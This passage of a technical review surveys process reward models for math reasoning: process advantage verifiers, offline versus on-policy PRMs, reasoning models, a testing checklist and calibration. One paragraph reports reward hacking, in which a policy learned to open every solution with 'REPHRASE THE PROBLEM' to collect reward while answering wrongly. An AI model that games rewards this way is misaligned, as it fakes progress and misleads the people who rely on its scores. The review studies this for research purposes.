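Setlur and colleagues reward this change in success rate, measured under a prover. They call a model trained to predict the prover's advantages a process advantage verifier (PAV). Their RL objective adds the advantages of a prover $\mu$ to the policy's success rate $J(\pi)$:

$$J_{\text{PAV}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \alpha \sum_{t}\ \mathbb{E}_{c_{t-1}\sim d_t^{\pi'}}\ \mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi}\left[A^{\mu}(c_{t-1}, s_t)\right]$$

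Here $d_t^{\pi'}$ is the distribution of prefixes that the previous version of the policy, $\pi'$, writes before step $t$. The gradient treats these prefixes as given, so the progress of later steps drops out and each step receives the effective reward:

$$V^{\pi}(c_t) + \alpha\, A^{\mu}(c_{t-1}, s_t)$$

The first term is larger for steps from which the policy already tends to succeed, and the second is larger for steps that help the prover. The second matters most on hard problems, where the policy almost always fails. If the policy succeeds 2% of the time after a sound step and 1% of the time after the flawed step in the table, its own values for the two steps differ by only 0.01. With the middling prover and $\alpha = 0.5$, and assuming the sound step leaves the prover's success rate unchanged, the effective rewards are 0.02 for the sound step and −0.19 for the flawed one, a gap of 0.21.

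With the strong or the weak prover, the gap would be only 0.015. A very strong prover succeeds, and a very weak one fails, almost regardless of what the policy writes, so both have advantages near zero on most steps. Training with either is therefore much like training on outcomes alone. The policy's own advantages are redundant in expectation, so Setlur and colleagues look for a prover that differs from the policy but is neither very strong nor very weak.

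When Setlur and colleagues used $V^{\pi} + \alpha V^{\mu}$ as the reward, with $V^{\mu}$ taken from a strong prover, the policy learned to begin every solution with the words "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and often went on to a wrong answer. Asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 members can form, it restated the question, wrote down the right formula and answered 104,005 instead of 12,650. The restatement earned a high reward because the prover could still solve the problem after it. Its advantage would have been about zero, because the prover could solve the problem just as well before the restatement.

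Values and advantages give the same result in an idealized update that compares every possible next step from a prefix, because they differ by an amount that doesn't depend on the step. Real training uses only the steps that the policy samples, so Setlur and colleagues attribute the practical benefit of advantages to less noisy gradients.

### What makes a good prover

Their main theorem states the condition more exactly. It assumes exact advantages, a small learning rate $\eta$ and a form of policy gradient called natural policy gradient, with a separate parameter for every step the policy could take from every prefix. With $\alpha = 1$, one update from $\pi_k$ to $\pi_{k+1}$ improves the policy's average value by at least

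$$\kappa\eta\left(\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathrm{Var}_{s\sim\pi_k}\!\left[A^{\mu}(c,s)\right]}_{\text{ability to tell steps apart}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k}\!\left[A^{\mu}(c,s)\,A^{\pi_k}(c,s)\right]}_{\text{alignment with the policy}}\right)$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant.

The first term is the variance of the prover's advantages across the steps that the policy might write. If the policy is equally likely to write the sound step and the flawed one, the variance is 0.04 with the middling prover, which is 1,600 times the 0.000025 with either of the others. The second term is positive if the prover's advantages and the policy's own tend to be high for the same steps. It can be negative, for instance if the prover's advantage is high for setting up an integral that the prover can evaluate and the policy can't.

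Neither term requires the prover to solve problems better than the policy does. A weaker prover's advantages can vary more across the policy's steps than the policy's own, and the theorem allows such a prover to improve a stronger policy. The bound can help rank provers, but it can't show that any of them beats outcome rewards, because it is zero without a prover even though outcome-only training can improve a policy.

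One way to get a suitable prover is to sample from the policy K times and keep a correct answer if any sample has one. This best-of-K policy raises a success rate of $p$ to $1-(1-p)^K$. When $p$ is small, this multiplies the gaps between steps by about K and the variance by about K², while any misalignment grows by at most a factor of about K. When $p$ is already high, a large K pushes every success rate towards 1 and the gaps disappear.

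Suppose a flawed step lowers the policy's success rate from 0.10 to 0.02. The drop is 0.08 for the policy, 0.27 for best-of-4 and 0.49 for best-of-32. On an easier problem, where a flawed step lowers the policy's rate from 0.50 to 0.30, the drop is 0.20 for the policy, 0.18 for best-of-4 and nearly zero for best-of-32. The best K therefore varies between problems, even for a single policy.

Setlur and colleagues first tested the theory on a toy task, using exact advantages instead of a learned PRM. The policy writes ten tokens from a vocabulary of 15 and earns a reward only if they contain a hidden sequence. A single parameter controls the prover's strength. With a well-chosen prover, the policy reached perfect accuracy in under 1,000 training iterations, while training with outcome rewards alone took more than 10,000. Only provers with a strength between 8 and 15 helped a policy that started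 at a strength of 5. Outside that range, the advantages were close to zero on most prefixes.

### Results with Gemma 2

For their main experiments, Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models with 2B, 9B and 27B parameters on the MATH dataset. For each of these policies, they collected more than 300,000 prefixes with estimated success rates and fine-tuned a 9B model to predict those rates.

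The search experiments used beam search, which extends several partial solutions in parallel and keeps the most promising after each step. The policy proposed three next steps for every partial solution, and PAV search kept those with the highest effective reward. The baseline was best-of-N selection with an outcome reward model (ORM), which learns to predict whether a finished solution is right. PAV search was more than 8% more accurate than the baseline, and it matched the baseline's accuracy using 1.5 times less compute with the 27B model and up to 5 times less with the 2B model. Another passage in the paper gives 5 to 10 times, so the exact saving is uncertain.

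That comparison changes the search method as well as the reward. In a closer comparison, both methods used beam search, but one scored partial solutions by the effective reward and the other by the policy's value alone. The effective reward was about eight times as compute-efficient, so beam search doesn't explain all of the gain.

For RL, Setlur and colleagues used the 2B and 9B models, further fine-tuned on correct solutions. With the PAV's rewards added to outcome rewards, the 2B model matched the accuracy of outcome-only training in a sixth of the iterations, and the 9B model in a fifth. Final accuracy was 6 to 7 points higher, at about 26% and 56% on a 500-problem test set. Three runs with different random seeds gave nearly identical accuracies. Compute fell less than the number of iterations because the PAV has to score every step. For the 2B model, they estimate 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations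 with the PAV and 5.9 × 10¹⁸ without it, a reduction of a little more than half. Collecting the PAV's training data takes further compute, since it needs roughly ten times as much data as an ORM.

The training also made the policy's solutions more varied. For every N up to 128, the chance that at least one of N samples was right was over 7 points higher than after outcome-only training. With 64 or more samples, the 2B model trained on outcomes alone did worse than the fine-tuned model it started from.

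As a control, Setlur and colleagues replaced the advantages with the starting policy's values. Test accuracy soon fell while the training reward kept rising. This didn't happen in the PAV runs, even though they weighted the process rewards heavily, with $\alpha$ set to 5 for the 2B model and 3 for the 9B model. In Jia and colleagues' two-position example, the prover starts to steer the policy the wrong way at a weight of only 2/3, so such cases can't have dominated on MATH.

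### How long a prover stays suitable

A fixed prover can become less useful during training, because both terms in the theorem depend on the current policy. The prover's ability to distinguish steps depends on which steps the policy still writes. If training cuts the chance of the flawed step in the table from 50% to 5%, the variance of the middling prover's advantages falls from 0.04 to 0.0076. The policy then has less to learn from the process reward, which is harmless. A loss of alignment is more worrying, because if the policy learns a method that the old prover can't finish, the prover's advantages will penalize the first steps of that method.

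The RL runs are some evidence that a prover can remain useful long after the policy has become better than it at solving problems. The provers were the fine-tuned 2B and 9B models, and Setlur and colleagues report that the policies overtook both within a few gradient steps. The PAVs stayed fixed but continued to help over runs of 10,000 iterations for the 2B policy and 5,000 for the 9B policy. For the 2B policy, the 2B prover was an earlier version of the same model, so its labels were out of date from the start.

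The experiments don't show when a prover stops being useful. Setlur and colleagues didn't compare a fixed prover with one they replaced during training, or report how the two terms in the theorem changed as the policy improved. Their policies also had limited room to change, because responses were capped at 512 tokens and training lightly penalized the policy for moving away from its starting point. A longer run that taught the policy to write much longer solutions and check its own work would be a harder test.

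Setlur and colleagues give a theorem for determining whether a given prover will improve a given policy, but they acknowledge that they don't know how to choose good provers for a whole sequence of policies. They suggest training the prover and the policy together, as in a two-player game, but largely leave this as an open question. They also note that fresh rollouts from the prover during RL would avoid a PAV's fitting errors but require more compute.

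### Which completer suits which goal

For finding errors, the best-supported choices are a completer trained on mathematics that solves the problem sometimes but not always, or two completers of different strength whose labels agree. Hard labels also seem preferable once the data is reasonably clean. Zhang and colleagues found little difference between PRMs trained on hard and soft labels before filtering, but a clear advantage for hard labels afterward. They argue that soft labels below 1 on correct steps make it harder for a PRM to distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones.

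A small completer can be enough. In *SCAN*, a PRM trained on cleaned labels from a 1.5B math model scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for one trained on PRM800K's human labels. Adding a large language model's judgments of each step may improve error-finding more than changing the completer. *SCAN*'s best PRM without outside judges scored 59.1, while a PRM from Zhang and colleagues, whose labels also drew on such judgments, scored 73.5. However, the two tied at 70.1% in best-of-8 selection with a Qwen math policy. Zhang and colleagues' own comparison of rollout and judge labels showed a similar pattern.

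The effective reward for guiding a search combines the policy's own value with the prover's advantage, so it requires success rates from rollouts completed by the policy as well as by the prover. Setlur and colleagues tried best-of-K versions of the 2B policy as provers, with K from 2 to 32, and best-of-4 gave the highest accuracy at every beam size. When they used provers of different sizes, the next larger model worked best for the 2B and 9B policies. For the 27B policy, the 9B prover beat the 27B one. Best-of-4 is probably the easiest choice to start with, since it doesn't require a second model.

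RL needs only the prover's advantages, because the outcomes of the policy's own solutions supply the other term. The evidence favors a weaker prover for RL than for search. The fine-tuned 2B model was the better of the two provers for both policies, even though the 9B policy was stronger than that prover from the beginning.

Setlur and colleagues also tried to make the 9B prover better at distinguishing good steps from bad ones by discounting its successes more when it needed more steps to finish. A bad step should then lower the score even if the prover recovers, because recovering takes extra steps. The 2B policy still learned less from this prover than from the ordinary 2B one. They explain that a strong prover tends to start its own solution instead of continuing the partial one, so it needs about the same number of steps whether the policy's last step was good or bad.

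## Testing a process reward model on a policy it was not trained on

People often apply an existing PRM, trained with a generator and a completer that somebody else chose, to their own policy. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, call such a PRM offline, and call a PRM on-policy if it was trained on solutions from the same policy it scores. They expect offline scores to be less accurate because the policy's solutions are out of distribution, meaning unlike the PRM's training data. But training a new PRM for every policy takes a lot of compute, so it matters how much accuracy an offline PRM loses and whether it still helps.

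The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) says that solutions by different models differ in length, quality and structure, among other ways. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a puzzle that gives the ten pairwise sums of five numbers and asks for the largest of the five. GPT-4o analyzes and calculates, a 72B Qwen model sets up equations, and a 1.5B Qwen model tries a few cases and gets the answer wrong. A PRM trained on only one of these styles has to generalize to the other two.

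### Seven PRMs and two families of policies

Liu and colleagues ran the broadest test, using seven openly available PRMs with policies from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 0.5B to 72B parameters. They used the PRMs either to pick among finished solutions (best-of-N) or to guide a search step by step. The baseline was majority voting, which takes the most common final answer and needs no PRM. The problems were 500 from the MATH test set (MATH-500) and the 30 from a 2024 high-school competition (AIME24). Most experiments used 4, 16, 64 or 256 samples per problem.

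With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500, search guided by the Skywork or Qwen2.5-Math PRMs improved markedly as the budget grew, while search guided by the Math-Shepherd or RLHFlow PRMs did worse than majority voting. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Skywork-PRM-7B and the Qwen2.5-Math PRMs again did well and the others did poorly. On AIME24, the chance that at least one sample was correct rose a lot with the budget, but the accuracy of the chosen answers rose only moderately, so the PRMs often failed to select correct answers that the policy had found.

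A good PRM can improve accuracy a lot. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 49.8% of MATH-500 problems correctly with a single solution and 66.4% with majority voting. Liu and colleagues' best strategy raised its accuracy to 80.6%.

The weak PRMs usually did less damage in best-of-N than in search. Liu and colleagues explain that search tends to get trapped in a local optimum when it uses an unreliable score to choose every step. A bad score in best-of-N can only cause the wrong choice among finished solutions, while a bad score during search can also make the search discard a partial solution that the policy would have completed correctly.

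### Policy mismatch or a weak PRM?

Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to poor generalization across policies. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the PRMs also differ in label quality and base model (the language model each PRM started from). The table shows five of the seven PRMs, including their F1 scores on ProcessBench. Four of those scores come from a comparison in *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

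| PRM | Base model | Source of the training data | ProcessBench F1 | Search with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on math | 31.5 | Below majority voting |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on math | 28.4 | Below majority voting |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct | 26.6 | Below majority voting |
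| Skywork-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Llama-2, fine-tuned on math, and Qwen2-Math models | 42.1 | Improves with budget |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math models | 73.5 | Improves with budget |

None of these five PRMs was trained on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They are all offline for this policy, so being offline can't explain why some failed and others worked. Sharing a base model with the policy didn't help either, since the two RLHFlow PRMs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and still failed. The PRMs that worked were also better at finding errors in general.

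Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the base model may matter. Sun and colleagues' comparison helps separate its effect from that of the labels, because it includes two PRMs built on the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The one trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels scored 56.5 on ProcessBench. The one trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s rollout labels scored 28.9, slightly below the Mistral-based PRM in the table, so a Qwen base model is not enough for a high score.

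Sun and colleagues also trained a PRM on the *Math-Shepherd* dataset without its step labels. They marked every step of a solution as correct if the final answer was right and as incorrect otherwise, and they let the model put some probability on a third class that absorbs doubtful labels. This PRM used the same base model and scored 53.0, a gain of 24 points. The gain came from changing the labels and the training method, which suggests that poor labels explain much of the older PRMs' weakness.

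The new PRM also did well on very different policies. Sun and colleagues tested it on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B, MetaMath-Mistral-7B, MuggleMath-13B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and report that best-of-N selection consistently beat majority voting. With eight samples, the gain reached 10.4 points for MetaMath-Mistral-7B and 11.2 for MuggleMath-13B. The test with Llama-3-70B-Instruct was certainly off-policy, but the one with MetaMath-Mistral-7B was close to on-policy if Liu and colleagues are right that a Mistral model fine-tuned on MetaMath produced the *Math-Shepherd* data.

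Some PRM errors have little to do with the policy. In one example from Liu and colleagues, every step of a geometry solution scores at least 0.90, even though the solution treats one leg of a right triangle as the hypotenuse and gets the wrong length. In another, a correct simplification of √242 scores 0.53. They found such errors on MATH problems, which the PRMs were trained on, as well as on AIME24.

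### What the training data does to length

The two RLHFlow PRMs make a better comparison because they share a base model but were trained on data from different sources. Liu and colleagues found that, for the same policy and budget, search used nearly twice as many tokens with the PRM trained on DeepSeek data as with the one trained on Mistral data. They traced this to a difference in the training data.

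| | Mistral data | DeepSeek data |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per response | 236.9 | 333.1 |
| Average tokens per step | 46.6 | 58.4 |

One example problem asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. Search with the Mistral-trained PRM used 890 tokens and ended with 660, which contains a 6. Search with the DeepSeek-trained PRM used 2,419 tokens, tried 200, 220, 2200 and several other candidates, and reached the right answer, 2220. Each PRM gave the final line of its search a score of 0.81, so the final scores don't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

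A link between training length and search length is plausible, but Liu and colleagues present it only as a possible cause. More than the generator may also have changed. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a similar pair of datasets from the same two models, and each model completed the rollouts for its own solutions. In such a pair, the success rates used to compute the labels change along with solution length.

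### A training set split by generator

In *PRM-BAS*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closer to a controlled test. Their models answer questions about images, such as charts and geometry diagrams. They built a training set from about 300,000 questions, using two policies, Qwen2-VL-7B and its successor Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At each point, the policy proposed several continuations of 30 tokens, and each continuation's soft label was the average success of rollouts from it. They then split the data by policy and trained one PRM on each part, starting both PRMs from Qwen2-VL-7B. Each PRM then guided Qwen2-VL-7B in a beam search that starts wide and narrows as the solution grows.

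| Training data from | MathVista | MathVision | ChartQA | M3CoT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B (on-policy) | 67.2 | 22.8 | 86.0 | 73.1 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (offline) | 65.2 | 23.4 | 85.4 | 70.4 | 61.1 |
| Both | 67.2 | 23.4 | 86.7 | 72.3 | 62.4 |

The on-policy PRM averaged 1.2 points higher than the offline PRM, scoring higher on three benchmarks and lower on MathVision. Hu and colleagues call the difference significant, but it is small compared with the gain from using either PRM. Qwen2-VL-7B averages 53.8 on these four benchmarks without a PRM, so the offline PRM achieved about 86% of the on-policy PRM's gain.

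Each policy both wrote the solutions and completed the rollouts in its subset, so the split changes the generator and the completer together. The subsets may also differ in size or difficulty. The mismatch is mild because the two policies are successive versions of one model family. The test resembles staleness in that respect, but it pairs data from the newer model with the older policy. Pairing data from the older model with the newer policy would be more informative about a PRM whose policy has improved since the labels were made.

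Hu and colleagues also applied the PRM trained on all the data to four policies that were not used to make it, and all four improved. In the next table, three policies start within 0.3 points of one another and the other two within 0.1, which makes their gains easier to compare.

| Policy | Relation to the training data | Without PRM | With PRM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Produced part of it | 53.8 | 62.4 | 8.6 |
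| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Same family | 54.1 | 60.7 | 6.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | Different family | 53.9 | 56.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Same family | 43.5 | 54.8 | 11.3 |
| InternVL2-2B | Different family | 43.4 | 50.9 | 7.5 |

At both levels of starting accuracy, the gain is smallest for the model from the other family. Hu and colleagues attribute this to InternVL's writing style, which was absent from the PRM's training data. This pattern is better evidence than the split itself that mismatch makes the PRM less useful, though InternVL models might also benefit less from any search, for instance if their samples are less varied.

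The gains are measured against a single answer, and the search uses roughly seven to nine times as many tokens. Majority voting over eight answers might have produced part of the improvement. The results therefore don't conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that some offline PRMs do worse than majority voting, because a PRM can beat a single answer and still lose to a vote.

Zhu and colleagues tried to make questions and solution steps less unfamiliar to their PRM by giving it similar questions, similar steps or both as reference material before it scored a step. Without reference material, the PRM averaged 59.9 on ProcessBench. Similar steps raised this to 63.0, similar questions to 65.0, and both to 65.8. Unfamiliar questions seem to be the larger problem here, but the comparison is indirect because they never varied the policy, and even the similar steps came from solutions to similar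 questions.

Implicit reward models, which compute their scores from a language model's log-probabilities, may be more sensitive to the policy than explicit reward models. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* cites work in which implicit models generalized worse to another policy's responses, with accuracy falling by up to 7%.

### Reasoning models

The mismatch is greater with reasoning models, which try approaches, express doubt and check their work in a long thinking trace before writing the solution. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on three reasoning models and four ordinary mathematical models. At each step, the policy proposed five continuations, each ending at a blank line, and the program kept the one the PRM scored highest. The table gives accuracy in percent, first for one unguided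 sample and then with the PRM.

| Policy | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (reasoning) | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30 → 36.4 | 66 → 68.8 | 24 → 25.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 17 → 24.6 | 40 → 54.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
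| NuminaMath-7B | 19 → 21.6 | 43 → 52.2 | 10 → 14.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11 → 18.8 | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 19.5 |

The PRM helped the ordinary models in all twelve comparisons but lowered the reasoning models' accuracy in eight of nine, by 0.7 to 4.6 points. DeepSeekMath, one of the models it helped, had also gone through RL but doesn't write thinking traces, so Dontsov and colleagues suspect that the traces are the problem, not RL itself.

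The evidence that the PRM fails to help reasoning models is stronger than the evidence that it harms them. On MATH-500, an accuracy near 72% has a standard error of about 2 points, and two of the three declines are no larger than that. The ninth comparison contradicts the general claim that PRMs don't help reasoning models. The distilled Llama model improved from 24% to 41.5% on OlympiadBench, the largest gain in the table, and Dontsov and colleagues don't explain it.

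The unguided scores are also surprisingly low. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, a 7B Qwen model also distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.4% on MATH-500 without a PRM, while the 8B Llama version scores 54% here. A tight length limit or an error in extracting the answers could cause this gap, and either would affect a thinking trace more than a short solution.

Liu and colleagues also found that reasoning models can gain from PRM-based methods. Their best strategy raised the 7B Qwen model's AIME24 score from 63.3% to 83.3%, or from 19 to 25 of the 30 problems. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the PRM from the effect of drawing many samples, so it is only weak evidence against Dontsov and colleagues. Selecting one of several complete solutions may also be safer than choosing among continuations hundreds of times within a single trace.

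#### Evidence from inside the PRM

Dontsov and colleagues looked for the cause in the PRM's internal activations. They first collected 12,000 steps from each policy and trained a linear probe, a simple regression, at every layer to predict the PRM's score for a step from that layer's activations. R² is the share of variation in the scores that a probe explains. For the ordinary models, R² started near zero and rose gradually, peaking in the second half of the network. For the reasoning models, it exceeded 0.6 from the second layer onwards. Early layers mostly reflect the surface features of a text, so they conclude that the PRM scores thinking traces largely by shallow features.

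Another reading is possible because a reasoning model's output contains both informal thinking and a tidy final solution. If the PRM scores one kind of text higher than the other, an early-layer probe could predict much of the variation in scores by distinguishing the two, even if deeper layers still determine which steps score higher within each kind.

They then trained sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope that people can interpret each feature. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features, with 60 active at a time. In layer 15 of the PRM's 28, they searched for features that were consistently more active on reasoning models' text than on ordinary models' text. They used 72 pairings of models and datasets to find candidates and another 36 to check them.

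Of the fifty features that passed, ten respond to mathematical content, such as equations or words like "slope" and "remainder". The other forty (80%) respond to formatting, including whitespace, punctuation and special characters.

The 80% figure covers only fifty features, about 0.15% of the total, which Dontsov and colleagues selected for distinguishing the two kinds of text. It doesn't mean that formatting determines 80% of the score. A language model could represent formatting without using it to judge a step, and the team didn't switch the features off to see whether the scores changed. *Reward Under Attack*, a 2026 stress test of leading PRMs, also gives some reason for doubt. It reports that rewording a correct solution barely changes its score, while the PRMs often miss reasoning that the testers deliberately corrupted. Rewording is a much smaller change than adding a thinking trace,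 so the two studies' findings could both be true.

#### Length as a cause, and PRMs for long traces

Even a PRM with no bias towards some style has more chances to make a mistake on a long trace. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compares four kinds of reward model in 14 domains and shows, in theory and in experiments, that a PRM's risk of error grows with the length of the reasoning. A PRM that misjudges 2% of steps independently would make at least one mistake in 18% of ten-step solutions and in 98% of 200-step traces. If the lowest step score decides the trace's score, wrongly giving one step a low score is enough to give a good trace a low score.

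PRMs are often trained only on short solutions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, for example, capped sequences at 512 tokens when they trained theirs, while a thinking trace can be thousands of tokens long.

*ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) introduces a PRM built for long traces, but first examines an existing one, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. The researchers collected traces on 1,000 problems from DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Flash Thinking model, then averaged the step scores that the Qwen PRM gave each trace. The R1 traces scored somewhat higher on average, but the two distributions overlapped heavily, which the researchers take as a sign that the PRM has limited ability to distinguish quality. That conclusion assumes that the two sets of traces differ in quality. Comparing right and wrong traces from a single model would be more informative about the PRM.

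### Why a benchmark score doesn't settle the matter

The F1 score on ProcessBench is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions that contain an error and the other on solutions that don't. It is useful for ruling out weak PRMs. Among the PRMs that Liu and colleagues tested, those that judged steps better also tended to give better search results on MATH.

The solutions in ProcessBench don't change with the policy. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B has the highest ProcessBench score of the five PRMs in the first table, but it failed to help reasoning models in eight of Dontsov and colleagues' nine comparisons.

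The benchmark also measures a different skill from the one best-of-N requires. To find errors, a PRM has to place each step on the correct side of a threshold, whereas in best-of-N it only has to rank several solutions to one problem. If an unfamiliar style lowers all of a policy's scores by the same amount, the PRM will flag correct steps as errors but still select the same solutions. Conversely, a PRM might score easy problems high and hard ones low, and so seem to separate right solutions from wrong ones, yet rank solutions to the same problem almost at random.

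Rare PRM mistakes are also a problem, because best-of-N selects the solution with the highest score. Suppose 40% of a policy's solutions are wrong, and 1% of those have a quirk that makes the PRM score them above any solution without it. Only 0.4% of all solutions are affected, or about 14 in a benchmark of 3,400, which would hardly change the F1 score. But best-of-N would select such a solution on 1.6% of problems with four samples per problem, and on 64% with 256.

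*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate PRMs by their effect on a policy's learning, which is a more demanding standard than performance on any fixed set of solutions. Training a policy takes a lot of compute, though, and testing PRMs on the policy's samples can rule out many of them first.

### A test on the policy's own solutions

1. **Sample from the policy.** Collect a few hundred problems that have checkable answers, resemble the intended use and don't appear in the PRM's training data. Sample as many solutions per problem as the real application will, with the same prompt, temperature and length limit.

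2. **Score the solutions.** Run the PRM once on every solution and keep all the step scores. Try several ways of combining them, such as the minimum, the average and the last score, and choose one on half of the problems. Report results only on the other half.

3. **Compare best-of-N with majority voting.** Both methods should use the same samples, at several values of N. Also include the accuracy of a single sample and the share of problems with at least one right sample, which is the most that any selection method could achieve. It is worth trying a weighted vote too, which adds up the scores of all solutions with the same answer. Liu and colleagues found that Skywork-PRM-7B did better this way (86.6% to 87.0%) than when it picked the top-scoring solution (83.0% to 85.8%). Majority voting achieved 86.8%, so the PRM added almost nothing to the final choice.

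4. **Check that the difference is large enough.** If two methods disagree on 10% of 500 problems, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1.4 points. A gap of 1 point then means little. When comparing newly trained PRMs, repeat the training as well. Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran each of their experiments with five random seeds and reported the standard deviation.

5. **Train an on-policy PRM for comparison.** It should have the same base model, training method and number of labels as an offline PRM trained alongside it, and differ only in whose solutions and rollouts it learned from. Comparing it with a downloaded PRM would repeat the confusion in the first table. With 5,000 solutions of six steps each and eight rollouts per step, the on-policy labels require 240,000 continuations. If the on-policy PRM is clearly better, two more training sets can help find the reason.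 One contains the policy's solutions with labels from the old completer, and the other contains the old solutions with labels from the policy's rollouts. If the on-policy PRM is no better, the problem probably lies in the labeling method or the base model.

6. **Look for length effects.** Among right solutions to the same problem, check whether the score rises or falls with the number of tokens or steps. Comparing only right solutions matters because wrong ones are often longer or shorter for good reasons. Then repeat a harmless step in some solutions and see whether their scores go up.

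7. **Look for format effects.** Remove headings and extra blank lines, or split the steps in different places, without changing the mathematics. Score the solutions again and count how often the PRM now selects a different answer. For a reasoning model, score the thinking trace and the final solution separately, since the PRM may work on one and fail on the other.

The test measures how well the PRM ranks the policy's solutions, but not whether a score of 0.7 corresponds to a 70% chance of success. That matters if the scores will also decide how much compute to spend on a problem. If the PRM will guide a search, the test should also include that search at its intended budget, because weak PRMs did more damage in search than in best-of-N.

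## Calibrating a fixed process reward model to a given policy

A PRM's input contains the problem and the steps so far, but no information about which policy will write the rest, so a prefix gets the same score for every policy, however much their success rates differ. The repair that takes the least work is to keep the PRM and calibrate it in the statistical sense, by learning a correction that matches its scores to the success rates of the policy in use.

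*Know What You Don't Know* tested the idea on six policies, mainly with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The problems came from MATH500 and from AIME24-25, a set of 60 competition problems from 2024 and 2025.

### Measuring the error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts prefixes into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the average success rate there:

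$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\,\bar r_b - \bar p_b\,\right|$$

Bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ prefixes, with average score $\bar r_b$ and average success rate $\bar p_b$. Suppose 60 of 100 prefixes score about 0.9 but succeed 60% of the time, and the other 40 score about 0.3 and succeed 25% of the time. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20.

The table gives each policy's accuracy with a single sample and the ECE of the Qwen PRM's scores before and after calibration. The two R1 policies are distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

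| Policy | MATH500 accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | AIME24-25 accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.4% | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.237 | 0.152 | 2.7% | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.155 | 0.141 | 9.3% | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.098 | 0.086 | 8.9% | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.131 | 0.091 | 7.8% | 0.476 | 0.076 |
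| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.110 | 0.086 | 14.1% | 0.508 | 0.069 |

On MATH500, the uncalibrated error is largest for the weakest policy and shrinks almost steadily as policy accuracy rises. Most of the error is overestimation. We would expect this from a PRM that scores every policy's prefixes by the same standard.

The PRM's training labels probably contribute too. Zhang and colleagues, who built this PRM, used consensus filtering, keeping only data where the rollout labels agreed with a language model's judgment of the steps. This pushes the scores towards measuring whether a step is correct, so part of the "error" comes from reading them as success rates.

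Training on soft labels doesn't in itself make a PRM overestimate success rates. In a control test by Qiao and colleagues, the PRM's errors centered on zero when the test success rates came from the same policy as the training labels and the problems were similar to the training problems.

### Learning the correction

*Know What You Don't Know* took 500 problems from the MATH training set and had the policy write eight solutions to each. The same policy then wrote eight continuations from every prefix of every solution, and their success rate became the target for that prefix. The paper mentions that a typical solution has 20 or more steps, which implies roughly 640,000 continuations per policy. The savings are therefore mostly in training, where the paper replaced the PRM's output layer and added small trainable adapters to every fourth layer, leaving the original weights unchanged.

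The new output layer predicts three quantiles of the success rate, at 10%, 50% and 90%. Among prefixes that look alike to the PRM, the true success rate should fall below the 10% quantile only one time in ten. For a quantile level $\beta$, a prediction $r$ and a measured success rate $p$, the loss is

$$\beta\,\max(0,\ p-r) + (1-\beta)\,\max(0,\ r-p)$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is 0.18 for a prediction that is 0.2 too high and 0.02 for one that is 0.2 too low, so training favors cautious, low estimates. The 50% quantile serves as the ordinary calibrated score.

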